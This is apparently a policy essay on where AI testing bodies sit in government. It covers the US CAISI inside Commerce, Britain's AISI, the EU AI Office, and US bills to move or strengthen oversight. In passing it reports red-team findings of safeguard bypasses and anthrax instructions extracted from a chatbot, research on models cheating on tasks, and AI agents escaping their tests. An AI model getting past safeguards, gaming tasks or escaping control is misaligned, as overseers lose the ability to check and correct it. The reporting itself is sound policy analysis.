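NIST, which houses CAISI, was already withholding findings before Trump's second term. In October 2024, researchers in a separate NIST testing program found 139 ways past AI safeguards. The systems they tested included a tool for making video avatars, a security product and Meta's Llama model. Llama, for example, would explain how to join terrorist groups if asked in Russian or in one of several Indian languages.

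The exercise also tested NIST's guidance on AI risks, and some of its categories reportedly proved too vague to use. Publishing the report would therefore have embarrassed both an American company and NIST. But anonymous sources blamed the coming change of administration. If they are right, officials held the report back before the new president had taken office or given any order. According to The Decoder, a former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden.

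One participant suspected the problem was the new administration's hostility to work on diversity. Another theory was that the government had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction than in the harms the exercise covered. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI plan called for the same kind of testing, so the method was acceptable to the administration by then.

The study matters here because replacing one president's appointees with another's would not have prevented its suppression. The case also fits neither a rivalry with security officials nor a direct order from the White House. Staff who expect their next superiors to dislike a report can leave it unpublished, which is harder for outsiders to notice than a deleted web page.

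### What developers learn from the ban

A developer that gives CAISI a model with its safeguards removed is showing that model to the department that can ban its export. Nothing public shows that CAISI's test of Anthropic's model led to the June ban. But Commerce acted only days after the test, and other developers can't see what the testers and the export officials told each other. The announcement of the May agreements lists a clear understanding of AI "in government" among their purposes, and it mentions no limit on what the rest of Commerce may do with the results.

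Still, refusing to cooperate would not have protected a developer from restrictions, since Commerce can restrict a model that CAISI has never seen. The developer's choice depends on how much sharing raises the risk. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a developer would gain 2 from sharing and lose 10 from a ban. If the chance of a ban is 30% without sharing and 35% with it, sharing adds an expected loss of only 0.5, so the developer should still share. It should stop only if sharing raises the chance by more than 20 percentage points. A good result from CAISI could even lower the chance of a ban, if the people making the decision took it into account.

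This may be why developers didn't abandon CAISI after June. OpenAI publicly asked for it to have more resources and responsibilities. Companies that fear arbitrary restrictions have good reason to want a competent tester who can say that a model is safe enough. But if decisions depend mainly on who has influence with the president, a company gains more from sending its executives to the White House than from working with CAISI.

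The ban could also make companies less candid in public. Anthropic had publicly warned about Mythos's hacking abilities, and two months later the government restricted Anthropic's models. A competitor with a similar model might describe that model's abilities less frankly. The effect would be hard to detect, because a company that played down a danger would look much like one that had found none.

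### The case for a civilian standards host

Commerce officials argue that if an intelligence agency ran the tests, companies would stop cooperating voluntarily and other countries would see the testing as a weapon, according to The Next Web. The argument is self-serving, since their department stood to lose the work, but it has some support. OpenAI talked with the administration about preserving CAISI's power, and much of the industry wanted CAISI to be its main contact. The British institute was also willing to publish a joint report with CAISI in July.

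A company's preference for CAISI doesn't necessarily show trust, though. The company may trust CAISI because its staff are skilled and keep secrets, or it may just prefer a tester that can't block its products. Foreign governments also have reason to doubt CAISI, because its tasks include resisting their regulations.

A stronger argument for keeping the center in Commerce is that a civilian agency can share its findings with other researchers, who can look for mistakes and repeat the tests. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that this would probably end if security agencies took more control. As a standards body, NIST also routinely seeks outside feedback. Anyone can comment on its draft guidance about uplift until February 22, 2027, and members of an outside consortium gave feedback on October's incident practices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response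 Practices*. By contrast, the NSA's threshold for covered frontier models is classified, so most of the people who could fix any flaws in it will never see it.

CAISI also attracted experts who might not have wanted to join an intelligence agency. Transformer wrote in July that CAISI had some of the best technical talent in Washington, and identified Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as its head of AI safety. By August, Gold described him as a former adviser to the office, and the Associated Press later reported other departures. The staff's expertise supports housing CAISI in a civilian agency only if they stay, and a year of lost directors and halted reports gives them reasons to leave.

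A civilian host can still do classified work. CAISI's agreements already allow it, and the NSA already works with CAISI. CAISI could publish the results that are safe to release and leave the rest to the NSA, but someone would have to decide which results are safe. In June that decision fell to officials including Cairncross, whose allies reportedly wanted more control over testing. CAISI had no legal right to publish over their objections.

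## The British and EU AI offices inside departments that promote the industry

Like CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) can't compel developers to cooperate, but it has far more staff and says more publicly about the leading American models. The EU's AI Office has had legal power over developers since August 2, 2026. Both belong to larger bodies that want the AI industry to grow, so comparing them helps separate the effects of an office's place in government from those of its powers.

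### AISI's move to the center of government

Until July 2026, AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Horton (2026), in *DSIT spending plans put digital government and AI at heart of reform*, describes that department's two roles as growing the country's technology economy and leading the shift to digital public services. Then a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished it. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments. (The website of the AI Security Institute still names the old department as its host.)

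The move did not separate testing from promotion, because the Cabinet Office also took on responsibility for AI strategy and for spreading AI through the public sector. A new AI Taskforce alongside the prime minister must find ways to use AI to increase growth and improve public services. The Cabinet Office also shares control of a £500 million fund that invests in British AI companies, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* It shares the fund with the business department, and the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, works for both departments, according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*.

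Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. When she stepped back, Narayan thanked her for building up AISI and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages companies to build data centers (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). She is now AISI's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser.

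An arrangement like this gives testers a direct route to the prime minister, which CAISI's staff lacked when the White House was deciding what to do about Anthropic's models. Transformer found that AISI seems to have more influence across its government than CAISI does, and mentions Leung's two jobs as one of AISI's links to the government. But if an adviser has to weigh a worrying test result against a plan for new data centers, people outside those discussions won't know how she weighed them.

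Some critics of the reorganization wanted the missions kept closer together. Dunlop argues in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that the old department could consider AI alongside other technologies and the government's own digital services. The minister for AI now divides his time between two departments, neither of which runs those services. She worries about poor coordination, and avoiding it is also the main argument for combined agencies.

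### Staff, money and ties to GCHQ

AISI has more than 100 technical staff, many of whom took a pay cut to leave technology companies, and an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A department that wanted to weaken its testers would hardly fund them this well, so the measurement problem that left safety research at the Atomic Energy Commission short of money does not seem to have hurt AISI so far.

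AISI has close ties to the intelligence agencies. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's codebreaking agency, became AISI's interim director. Some of the staff also come from intelligence agencies, according to a May 2026 New York Times report carried by The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. AISI works with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre, and they are now planning how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

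The government renamed the institute in February 2025, replacing "safety" with "security". The technology secretary, Kyle (2025), told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute, an American research group, took AISI's partnership with a defense ministry laboratory as a sign that the government was turning toward military and intelligence uses of AI.

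These ties create a weaker conflict than the NSA's, because GCHQ doesn't control AISI's budget or decide what it publishes. The institute can use GCHQ's knowledge of hacking without belonging to it. Still, if AISI finds that a model can break into widely used software, its partners may want to learn the method as well as be warned about it. Strict non-disclosure agreements would keep staff from telling the public much about such a case.

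### Partnerships with the companies it tests

The British government is also a partner of the companies whose models AISI examines. It announced a partnership with Anthropic when it renamed the institute, according to TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*, and AISI has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. In October 2026 the government said that two pilot projects using frontier AI had helped find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in its own systems, and that it would expand the work (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)). It announced in the same press release that AISI was testing the latest models.

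The government therefore wants these models for itself. When the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two of them in June, Narayan wrote that the main lesson was that "access to AI capabilities is crucial" (Sky News, *Anthropic withdraws access to powerful AI model after US government order*, 2026). A minister who thinks this has a reason to stay on good terms with developers. But a company that hopes to work with the British government also has a reason to let AISI test its models, and if it refuses, ministers can raise the matter in other conversations with the company.

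### The model that AISI did not receive

In April 2026 AISI was the only government organization outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. In September it did not receive a later version, Mythos 5.1, before release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. It cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit the model, although similar American organizations received it. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the news raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

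It isn't clear whose decision this was. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testers outside the United States from such models. But at about the same time, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, as the Cabinet Office told LBC in *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Any American ban therefore either did not cover every model or came later. By October 12, AISI was testing new models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Cabinet Office said this followed work with developers "and the US Government", which suggests that Washington had at least some say.

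The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded that an institute relying on voluntary testing "has no teeth" and that testing should be mandatory. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes him but adds that one withheld model may not amount to a policy. The tests in October support that caution. Even so, for several weeks Britain could only negotiate, because AISI had no right to the model that it could enforce in court.

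### Does the British government suppress AISI's findings?

The risk of losing its access has not kept AISI from publishing critical findings in 2026. It released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Its testers needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips. Transformer notes that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

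Another AISI report was awkward for American developers as a group. It compared the hacking skills of leading "open" models, which anyone can download, with those of closed ones. Two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In July the US commerce secretary had cited a joint British and American test of a different Chinese model to show that the United States was ahead. AISI also found that the Americans were ahead, but that their lead was shrinking.

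AISI has also published research on models that cheat by pursuing a task in ways the rules forbid. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) summarizes AISI's warning that cheating may become more damaging and harder to detect as models improve. The warning is unwelcome to a government that wants civil servants to rely on AI agents as part of its growth agenda, because it implies that the agents may break rules without anyone noticing.

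So the host department does not routinely suppress bad news about AI. However, most of this news concerned foreign companies, and publishing it helps the government's reputation. When Burnham faced questions about Mythos 5.1, his officials replied that Britain had the "best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally". Each finding about an American model supports that boast. The host would face a harder test if AISI found a serious flaw in a tool the civil service already used, or in the product of a company the government had invested in. No such case is public, which could mean none has arisen or that AISI reported it privately.

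Developers also hear about most flaws first so that they can fix them. This is sensible, but it gives the public an incomplete picture. The New York Times watched AISI's testers extract instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot but agreed not to name the chatbot for safety reasons, so readers did not learn which company had to deal with the danger.

### Plans to give AISI a legal basis

Soon after the 2024 election, the government told technology companies that a coming AI bill would make the institute an arm's-length body, which is publicly funded but has some independence from ministers in its daily work, according to eWeek. The bill did not become law. In July 2025, a member of parliament asked whether ministers planned to give the institute statutory powers. The minister replied that existing regulators should supervise most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security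 Institute*).

The question came up again after AI agents escaped their tests in the summer of 2026. In October, Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary" and explore changes to a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, pointed out that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or duty on AI developers. She told ITPro in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that even a rule on reporting incidents might apply only to the victims, such as hospitals and utilities.

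Other proposals go much further. In September, Alex Sobel, a member of parliament, introduced a bill that would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain and restrict the resources needed to build it. It would require much more supervision, but bills from individual members seldom pass without government support. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" while demands for regulation grow.

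A law could protect AISI's budget and its right to publish without giving it any power to punish companies. That would keep a possible advantage of leaving AISI as it is, because developers may show unfinished work more readily to scientists who can't punish them, just as pilots report their mistakes to NASA. If AISI could block a release, a company's lawyers would probably want to check every document before its engineers sent it.

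### The EU's AI Office and its two jobs

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces many of them, created the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024 (*Il sistema di vigilanza sull'applicazione dell'AI Act*, 2024). The office is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's directorate for digital policy, which funds AI research and encourages European companies to use AI. The office does some of this work itself.

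The AI Act, which the EU office enforces, has the same two aims. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) found that the original proposal set out both to promote the use of AI and to manage its risks, and judged the balance broadly right. Some critics expected the law to stifle innovation, while others thought it would leave the largest companies almost untouched.

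In July 2026 the office had 145 staff in six teams (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team had 38, so about half the office worked on supervision. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research group, put the number working on enforcement at about 35, close to the size of the compliance team alone. On either count, the office has fewer people supervising frontier models for the whole EU than AISI has technical staff.

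### What the office can demand since August

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include frontier models. It exercises this power through the AI Office (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains the powers in the order the office would probably use them.

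Under Article 91, the office can demand documents from a developer, such as test reports and summaries of training data. If these aren't enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer must provide access to the model, including its source code on request. The office can also evaluate a model after a panel of scientists alerts it to a serious risk. Under Article 93, the Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can instead accept a developer's promise to fix the problem and make that promise legally binding.

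A developer that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent, the maximum would be more than €9 billion. Even a 1% chance of that fine is an expected loss of more than €90 million, so Alphabet has a good financial reason to answer a request for information.

Most large developers have also signed a voluntary code that shows how to comply. Meta has not, and Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and ask the others more questions. This rewards cooperation, but signing doesn't prove that a company's models are safe, so the office could scrutinize the wrong company most closely.

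### Independence for national authorities but not for the Commission

The office enforces only part of the AI Act. National authorities supervise many of the products that use AI. The European Commission's text of *Article 70* requires these authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias", and requires member states to give them enough money and enough experts in AI, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Members of the authorities may not do anything incompatible with their duties.

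The Act sets no equivalent standard for the AI Office. The EU's treaties require the Commission to be independent, but mainly in the sense that its members may not take instructions from national governments or other outsiders. They don't stop the head of DG CONNECT from instructing the people who enforce the AI Act. The Commission therefore polices an industry it wants to expand. It doesn't inspect its own use of AI, because Article 70 gives that job to the European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent watchdog that supervises all EU institutions' use of AI.

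One defense of this difference is that the Commission is harder for a company to influence than a small national agency. A government might go easy on its country's one successful AI company, whereas the Commission has to consider 27 countries. But the Commission can still have reasons to favor European developers or avoid a trade dispute. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price". Another part of the Commission conducts the EU's trade negotiations, which an AI fine could harm.

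### Italy's disputed choice

National governments can meet the Article 70 standard by creating a new authority or using existing ones. BEUC's *Need for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act* (2024), a letter from a European consumer group to the Commission, called for independent authorities before most governments had chosen theirs. Italy's government had already proposed two existing agencies: AgID, which promotes digital technology in public administration, and ACN, the national cybersecurity agency.

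The campaign groups Privacy Network, The Good Lobby and Centro Hermes objected in *Motivazioni e Caratteristiche dell'Autorità Nazionale per l'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2025) that both agencies carry out government policy and that the prime minister's office chooses their heads. They wanted a new independent authority, with the existing competition regulator supervising products on the market. But their plan had a similar flaw, because it expected the new authority to work with the government on industrial policy. Opposition senators also proposed a separate authority, in *Istituzione dell'Autorità nazionale per l'intelligenza artificiale e le neurotecnologie* (Basso, Boccia and colleagues, 2024).

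The Commission sent Italy a formal opinion on the bill in November 2024. According to the campaigners, it reminded Italy that the authorities needed the independence EU law requires of watchdogs for police data. Such watchdogs take no instructions, control their own staff and have a separate budget. The AI Act applies that strict standard only to authorities overseeing certain sensitive uses, such as policing and border control. *Ancora sul “ddl intelligenza artificiale”* (Burelli, 2025), a law professor's analysis, also finds that the formal objections concerned two other articles of the bill, one on favoring data centers in Italy and one on labeling AI content. The campaigners therefore seem to have read more into the opinion than it contained.

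Italy kept its choice, and a law of September 2025 made ACN the main market surveillance authority, according to CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. Speziale (2026) criticizes the decision in *Le autorità nazionali per l'intelligenza artificiale. Prime riflessioni critiche* and argues that high-risk AI needs genuinely independent oversight. Italy can answer that Article 70 allows existing authorities to do the job and that ACN already employs scarce security experts.

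If the strict standard applied to the EU AI Office, the office would fail it too. Its staff work for a directorate with other goals, and it has no separate budget to protect it from that directorate.

### How the simplification law affects enforcement

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU rules. It would delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The Commission tied the delay to the technical standards and inspection bodies that companies would need to comply, which weren't ready. The omnibus has since become law, and the official text of the Act included its changes by July 27, 2026.

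Christoph found that the proposal left the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models intact. The office would also become the only supervisor of AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as a frontier developer's chatbot, and of AI built into the largest online platforms. Having one supervisor for both the model and the chatbot should avoid gaps and contradictory orders. But the change would move work from national authorities, which Article 70 requires to be independent, to an office with no such requirement.

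Critics mainly want the Commission to use its powers soon. Before August 2, researchers and campaign groups urged it to act "with confidence and resolve", and Touzet suggested concentrating on the few developers with the most capable models. Pour Demain, a Swiss policy group, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The European Parliament had earlier gone further, calling for a separate European AI agency in 2017 and again in 2019 (Stix, 2021, *Foundations for the Future*), but the AI Act did not create one.

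The Commission's reply has been mild. An official told Soares the office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers, and the Commission has asked for 38 more posts, which depend on the 2027 budget. The extra staff would ease the shortage but report to the same superiors.

### What legal power adds

The Mythos 5.1 episode shows the clearest benefit of legal power. If a company offers a model in the EU and refuses to show it to the AI Office, the office can demand access and the Commission can fine the company, whereas AISI could only ask again.

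This advantage is smaller before a model's release, when testing can prevent the most harm. The AI Act does not require companies to submit every new model for government testing before selling it, and a company that keeps a model out of Europe may have no obligations to the office. The United States could also forbid a developer to share a model abroad, in which case the Commission could keep the model off the European market but could not examine it. In April, before the EU's powers took effect, Anthropic gave Mythos to AISI and to no other government body outside the United States. No law required Anthropic to share the model, but AISI's skills and reputation were enough to get access.

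An office's legal powers can also affect what developers tell it. In the earlier example, a legal duty to report made a developer share a known result that it would otherwise have withheld. The AI Office can create that pressure, unlike AISI. But an engineer with an early suspicion may prefer to call AISI, since an AI Office official might have to open a case. The EU would then get more complete records of known dangers, while Britain would get more informal warnings.

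DG CONNECT also enforces the EU's law on online platforms, and its record there is some evidence that a department can act against an industry it promotes. Within months of that law taking effect for the largest platforms in August 2023, the Commission opened proceedings against X, and cases against TikTok, Meta and others followed. None led to a fine in the first year, and the team enforcing that law had more staff and experience than the AI Office has. The AI Office has had its own powers for only four months, so it is too early to tell whether it will be as willing to open cases.

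The EU's law protects the office from uncooperative developers much better than from its own superiors. It defines what the Commission may demand, but lets the Commission decide when to investigate and how severely to punish. If DG CONNECT wanted to spare a promising European developer, the office's staff would have no separate leader who could overrule that decision. AISI's staff would be in the same position if the Cabinet Office told them not to publish.

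## Proposals to move AI oversight to another agency

CAISI, the American testing office, has no legal power over developers and no legal protection from its superiors. Since September 2025, members of Congress and two of the companies CAISI tests have proposed laws that would change one or both. Most would leave the work in the Commerce Department. One would have the Energy Department test models, and another would let the Department of Homeland Security shut them down. Congress had passed none of the proposals by December 5, 2026.

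### Proposals that stay in Commerce

The AI Security and Innovation Act would change the least. Its revised text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would write CAISI into law, keep it inside NIST and authorize $20 million a year for it. Testing would remain voluntary, and CAISI's director would have no power to make or enforce rules. But the director would gain the right to join the White House's interagency discussions of AI policy. This would be a useful protection, since officials kept CAISI out of meetings in June.

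The bill says that the commerce secretary "may" study moving CAISI out of NIST, although Transformer reported that it calls for the study. The study would consider only other places within Commerce, so CAISI would stay under the secretary whatever the result. The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 in June. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, withdrew an amendment that would have raised the budget to $100 million, because House rules capped what the bill could authorize.

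The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, an earlier discussion draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, was more ambitious. It would move CAISI out of NIST, put it directly under the commerce secretary and give it $100 million a year for three years. CAISI would license private auditors to inspect frontier developers and could refer the auditors' findings to the attorney general.

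The auditors would judge whether a developer had reduced the risk of catastrophe enough that a model's expected benefits outweighed it. This partly answers the objection that safety officials ignore the harm caused by delay, because an auditor would have to weigh the benefits but would have no duty to promote AI. However, the draft's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so an auditor would not have to consider what the NSA or the Pentagon might do with a model.

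Both texts would also write CAISI's competing mandates into law. Under the draft, CAISI would have to speed up the adoption of AI and measure AI's risks to national security. Under the committee's bill, it would have to measure risks and keep the United States in the lead. Commerce can currently change CAISI's tasks by itself, but under either text only Congress could remove the promotional ones.

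Under both texts, CAISI would also need a developer's consent to publish information the developer gave it, and no government could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. This would reassure a company that fears another export ban. But it would not stop the Pentagon from using the information in a contract negotiation, or the NSA from using it for espionage, because neither use is regulation.

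The Great American draft never became a bill. It would have overridden state AI laws too broadly for most Democrats, according to Transformer. In July its sponsors introduced a narrower successor, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which doesn't mention CAISI. Under the act, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license auditors and receive reports of serious incidents within 72 hours. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes leaving audits to private specialists because it thinks they have more expertise and capacity than the department.

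The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office adds that no other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. This would spare developers contradictory orders from several agencies. But if Commerce held back to protect American exports, no other federal official could use this power.

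### What the two companies want

OpenAI and Anthropic would also concentrate the work in one civilian office, but limit its power over them. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed that CAISI's director report to the commerce secretary or another senior Cabinet official. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to go through its tests before release. Developers would publish the findings and explain how they had responded, but CAISI could not block a release.

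Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release a model without penalty if CAISI missed a legal deadline for finishing its tests. OpenAI argues that a slow office should not hold up useful products. But a host agency that favored quick releases could easily get them by leaving the testers short of staff and letting the deadline pass. OpenAI calls for adequate funding, but Congress and the host agency would control that.

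Politico made Anthropic's draft bill public on October 16, 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that AI-powered fraud would not count. Every other federal agency would lose the power to suspend a model.

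Anthropic has an obvious interest in this, because Commerce made it withdraw two models in June without asking a judge. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, called the bill reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, reprints comments in which Bullock accepted that someone who cares about safety might still want to limit the shutdown power, since a president could abuse it against a company he disliked. Bullock was more critical of the bill's approach to private evaluators, who would only have to register with Commerce. He expected that, without licensing, they would compete for customers by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

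Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company would revise the draft to leave the states a larger role, including in setting standards for evaluators. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi found the planned revision an improvement but still unacceptable.

### Proposals that choose another department

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would give oversight to the Energy Department. It is the only one of these proposals that would make government testing compulsory from the start. The department would have 90 days to set up a testing program. Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights (the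 numbers a model learns during training).

A developer that refused to take part could not release its model and would owe at least $1 million a day. The ban applies only to developers that refuse, so one that took part could release its model even after very poor test results. The bill leaves stronger measures for later. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would recommend to Congress a permanent oversight system, which could include licenses or a new agency. The secretary would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalization.

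A House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), developers would have 15 days to report serious incidents. They would not have to report incidents during structured testing, and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. It might therefore not have covered the escape that OpenAI disclosed in July, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

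| Proposal | Host | Powers over developers | Host's other missions | Rules on information | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | NIST, in Commerce | None; voluntary testing | Promoting US industry; export controls | Secret unless the developer agrees; not for use in regulating the developer | Approved by a House committee |
| Great American AI Act draft | Commerce, outside NIST | Compulsory audits by licensed private firms | As above | As above, for information given to CAISI | Never introduced |
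| FRONTIER Act | Commerce, under a new official | Private audits; incident reports; temporary suspensions | As above | Only staff who need incident reports may see them; state attorneys general may opt in | In House committees; sponsors rewriting it |
| OpenAI blueprint | Commerce or another Cabinet department | Compulsory testing later; no power to block | Depends on the department | Developers publish findings and responses | Company proposal |
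| Anthropic draft | Commerce | Private evaluations; suspension by court order | Promoting US industry; export controls | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours | Company revising it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Slowdown and shutdown orders | Protecting civilian networks; border and law enforcement work | Incident reports within 15 days | In a House committee |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy | Compulsory testing before release | Nuclear weapons; building AI for science | Code, data and weights on request; no limits on use | In a Senate committee |

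### The case for the Energy Department

The Energy Department's laboratories design nuclear weapons and employ scientists with security clearances. To test whether a model could help somebody build such a weapon, a tester has to know which of its answers are correct, and much of that knowledge is classified. The department also owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers. If testers ran a model on those machines instead of the developer's, they could keep their questions secret from the developer, which would make it harder to train a model to pass the test.

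Some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving CAISI to Energy, State or the Pentagon, according to Transformer, because Commerce's mission of promoting growth can conflict with safety. Energy doesn't run the trade offices that sell American AI abroad or administer the export controls that Commerce used against Anthropic. A finding that embarrassed an American developer would do less damage to Energy than to Commerce. But Energy could pass the finding to Commerce, so developers would have to trust both departments.

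The move would also create a conflict because the Department of Energy builds AI itself under the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order directed the department to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, train scientific AI models on it, and use AI agents to automate research. A month later, the department announced agreements to work on the project with 24 organizations, including all five developers that now have testing agreements with CAISI.

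Testers at the Department of Energy might find that a partner's newest model tends to evade its controls while scientists in the same department are waiting to use it and their leaders have promised the White House results. The Atomic Energy Commission, whose laboratories the department inherited, faced the same conflict over reactors.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make this conflict worse, because it sets no limit on what the department may do with the weights and training data it collects. General laws restrict what officials may disclose about a company's trade secrets, but the bill would not stop a laboratory from using a model in its own research after receiving it for testing. A developer might also worry that laboratory staff who examined its model would later work with a competitor. It would still have to hand over the files, but it could choose not to share its researchers' informal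 suspicions.

Another drawback is that secrecy could lead an agency with a weaker conflict to conceal more. The bill provides for classified testing and requires a report to each developer, but it doesn't require the department to publish anything. In the earlier example, an agency lost 5 by disclosing a flaw and 30 if people found out that it had hidden one. If Commerce faced those losses and a 20% chance of exposure, it would disclose the flaw, because hiding it would have an expected loss of 6. Energy might lose only 2 by disclosing, since it has no AI exports to protect. But if classification cut the chance of exposure to 5%, Energy would hide the flaw, because its expected loss from doing so would be just 1.5.

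The best argument for accepting these conflicts is that the two kinds of work help each other. Scientists who use AI agents every day see failures that a short test would miss, and a laboratory with its own AI projects may find it easier to recruit testers. Congress considered this combination in a 2024 bill, since lapsed, that would have given the department $2.4 billion a year for five years both to develop AI and to evaluate its risks, according to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*. The annual amount is 120 times what the House committee approved for CAISI.

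CAISI could also use the department's resources without moving there. OpenAI proposes that the White House direct the security and science agencies to lend CAISI staff and data, and that CAISI get access to classified computers through agreements with them. CAISI would then decide what to test and what to publish. But it would depend on the lending agencies' priorities, just as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission depended on the reactor developer's priorities when it relied on the developer's laboratories. If the Genesis Mission needed the supercomputers, CAISI's testers might have to wait. The arrangement would work better if a law guaranteed them a share of the computing time.

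### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump could move some oversight work without waiting for Congress. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force he announced on October 4, 2026, has 120 days to report. Its charter allows an extension or a transfer of its functions to a government agency, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

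Trump wrote that the task force would make sure America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and would protect Americans' interests, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton sees no conflict between these aims. He told the Journal that falling behind would increase the risks from adversaries, and that being first would leave the country better able to deal with them. His argument is serious if a rival is close behind and less careful, but it is little help when the danger comes from an American model and the remedy is to delay that model.

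The members already have stakes in the outcome. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The members also include Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department is fighting Anthropic in court, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. David Sacks, who warned against overzealous testing, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Officials told the Journal that the group would leave industry mainly responsible for managing risks.

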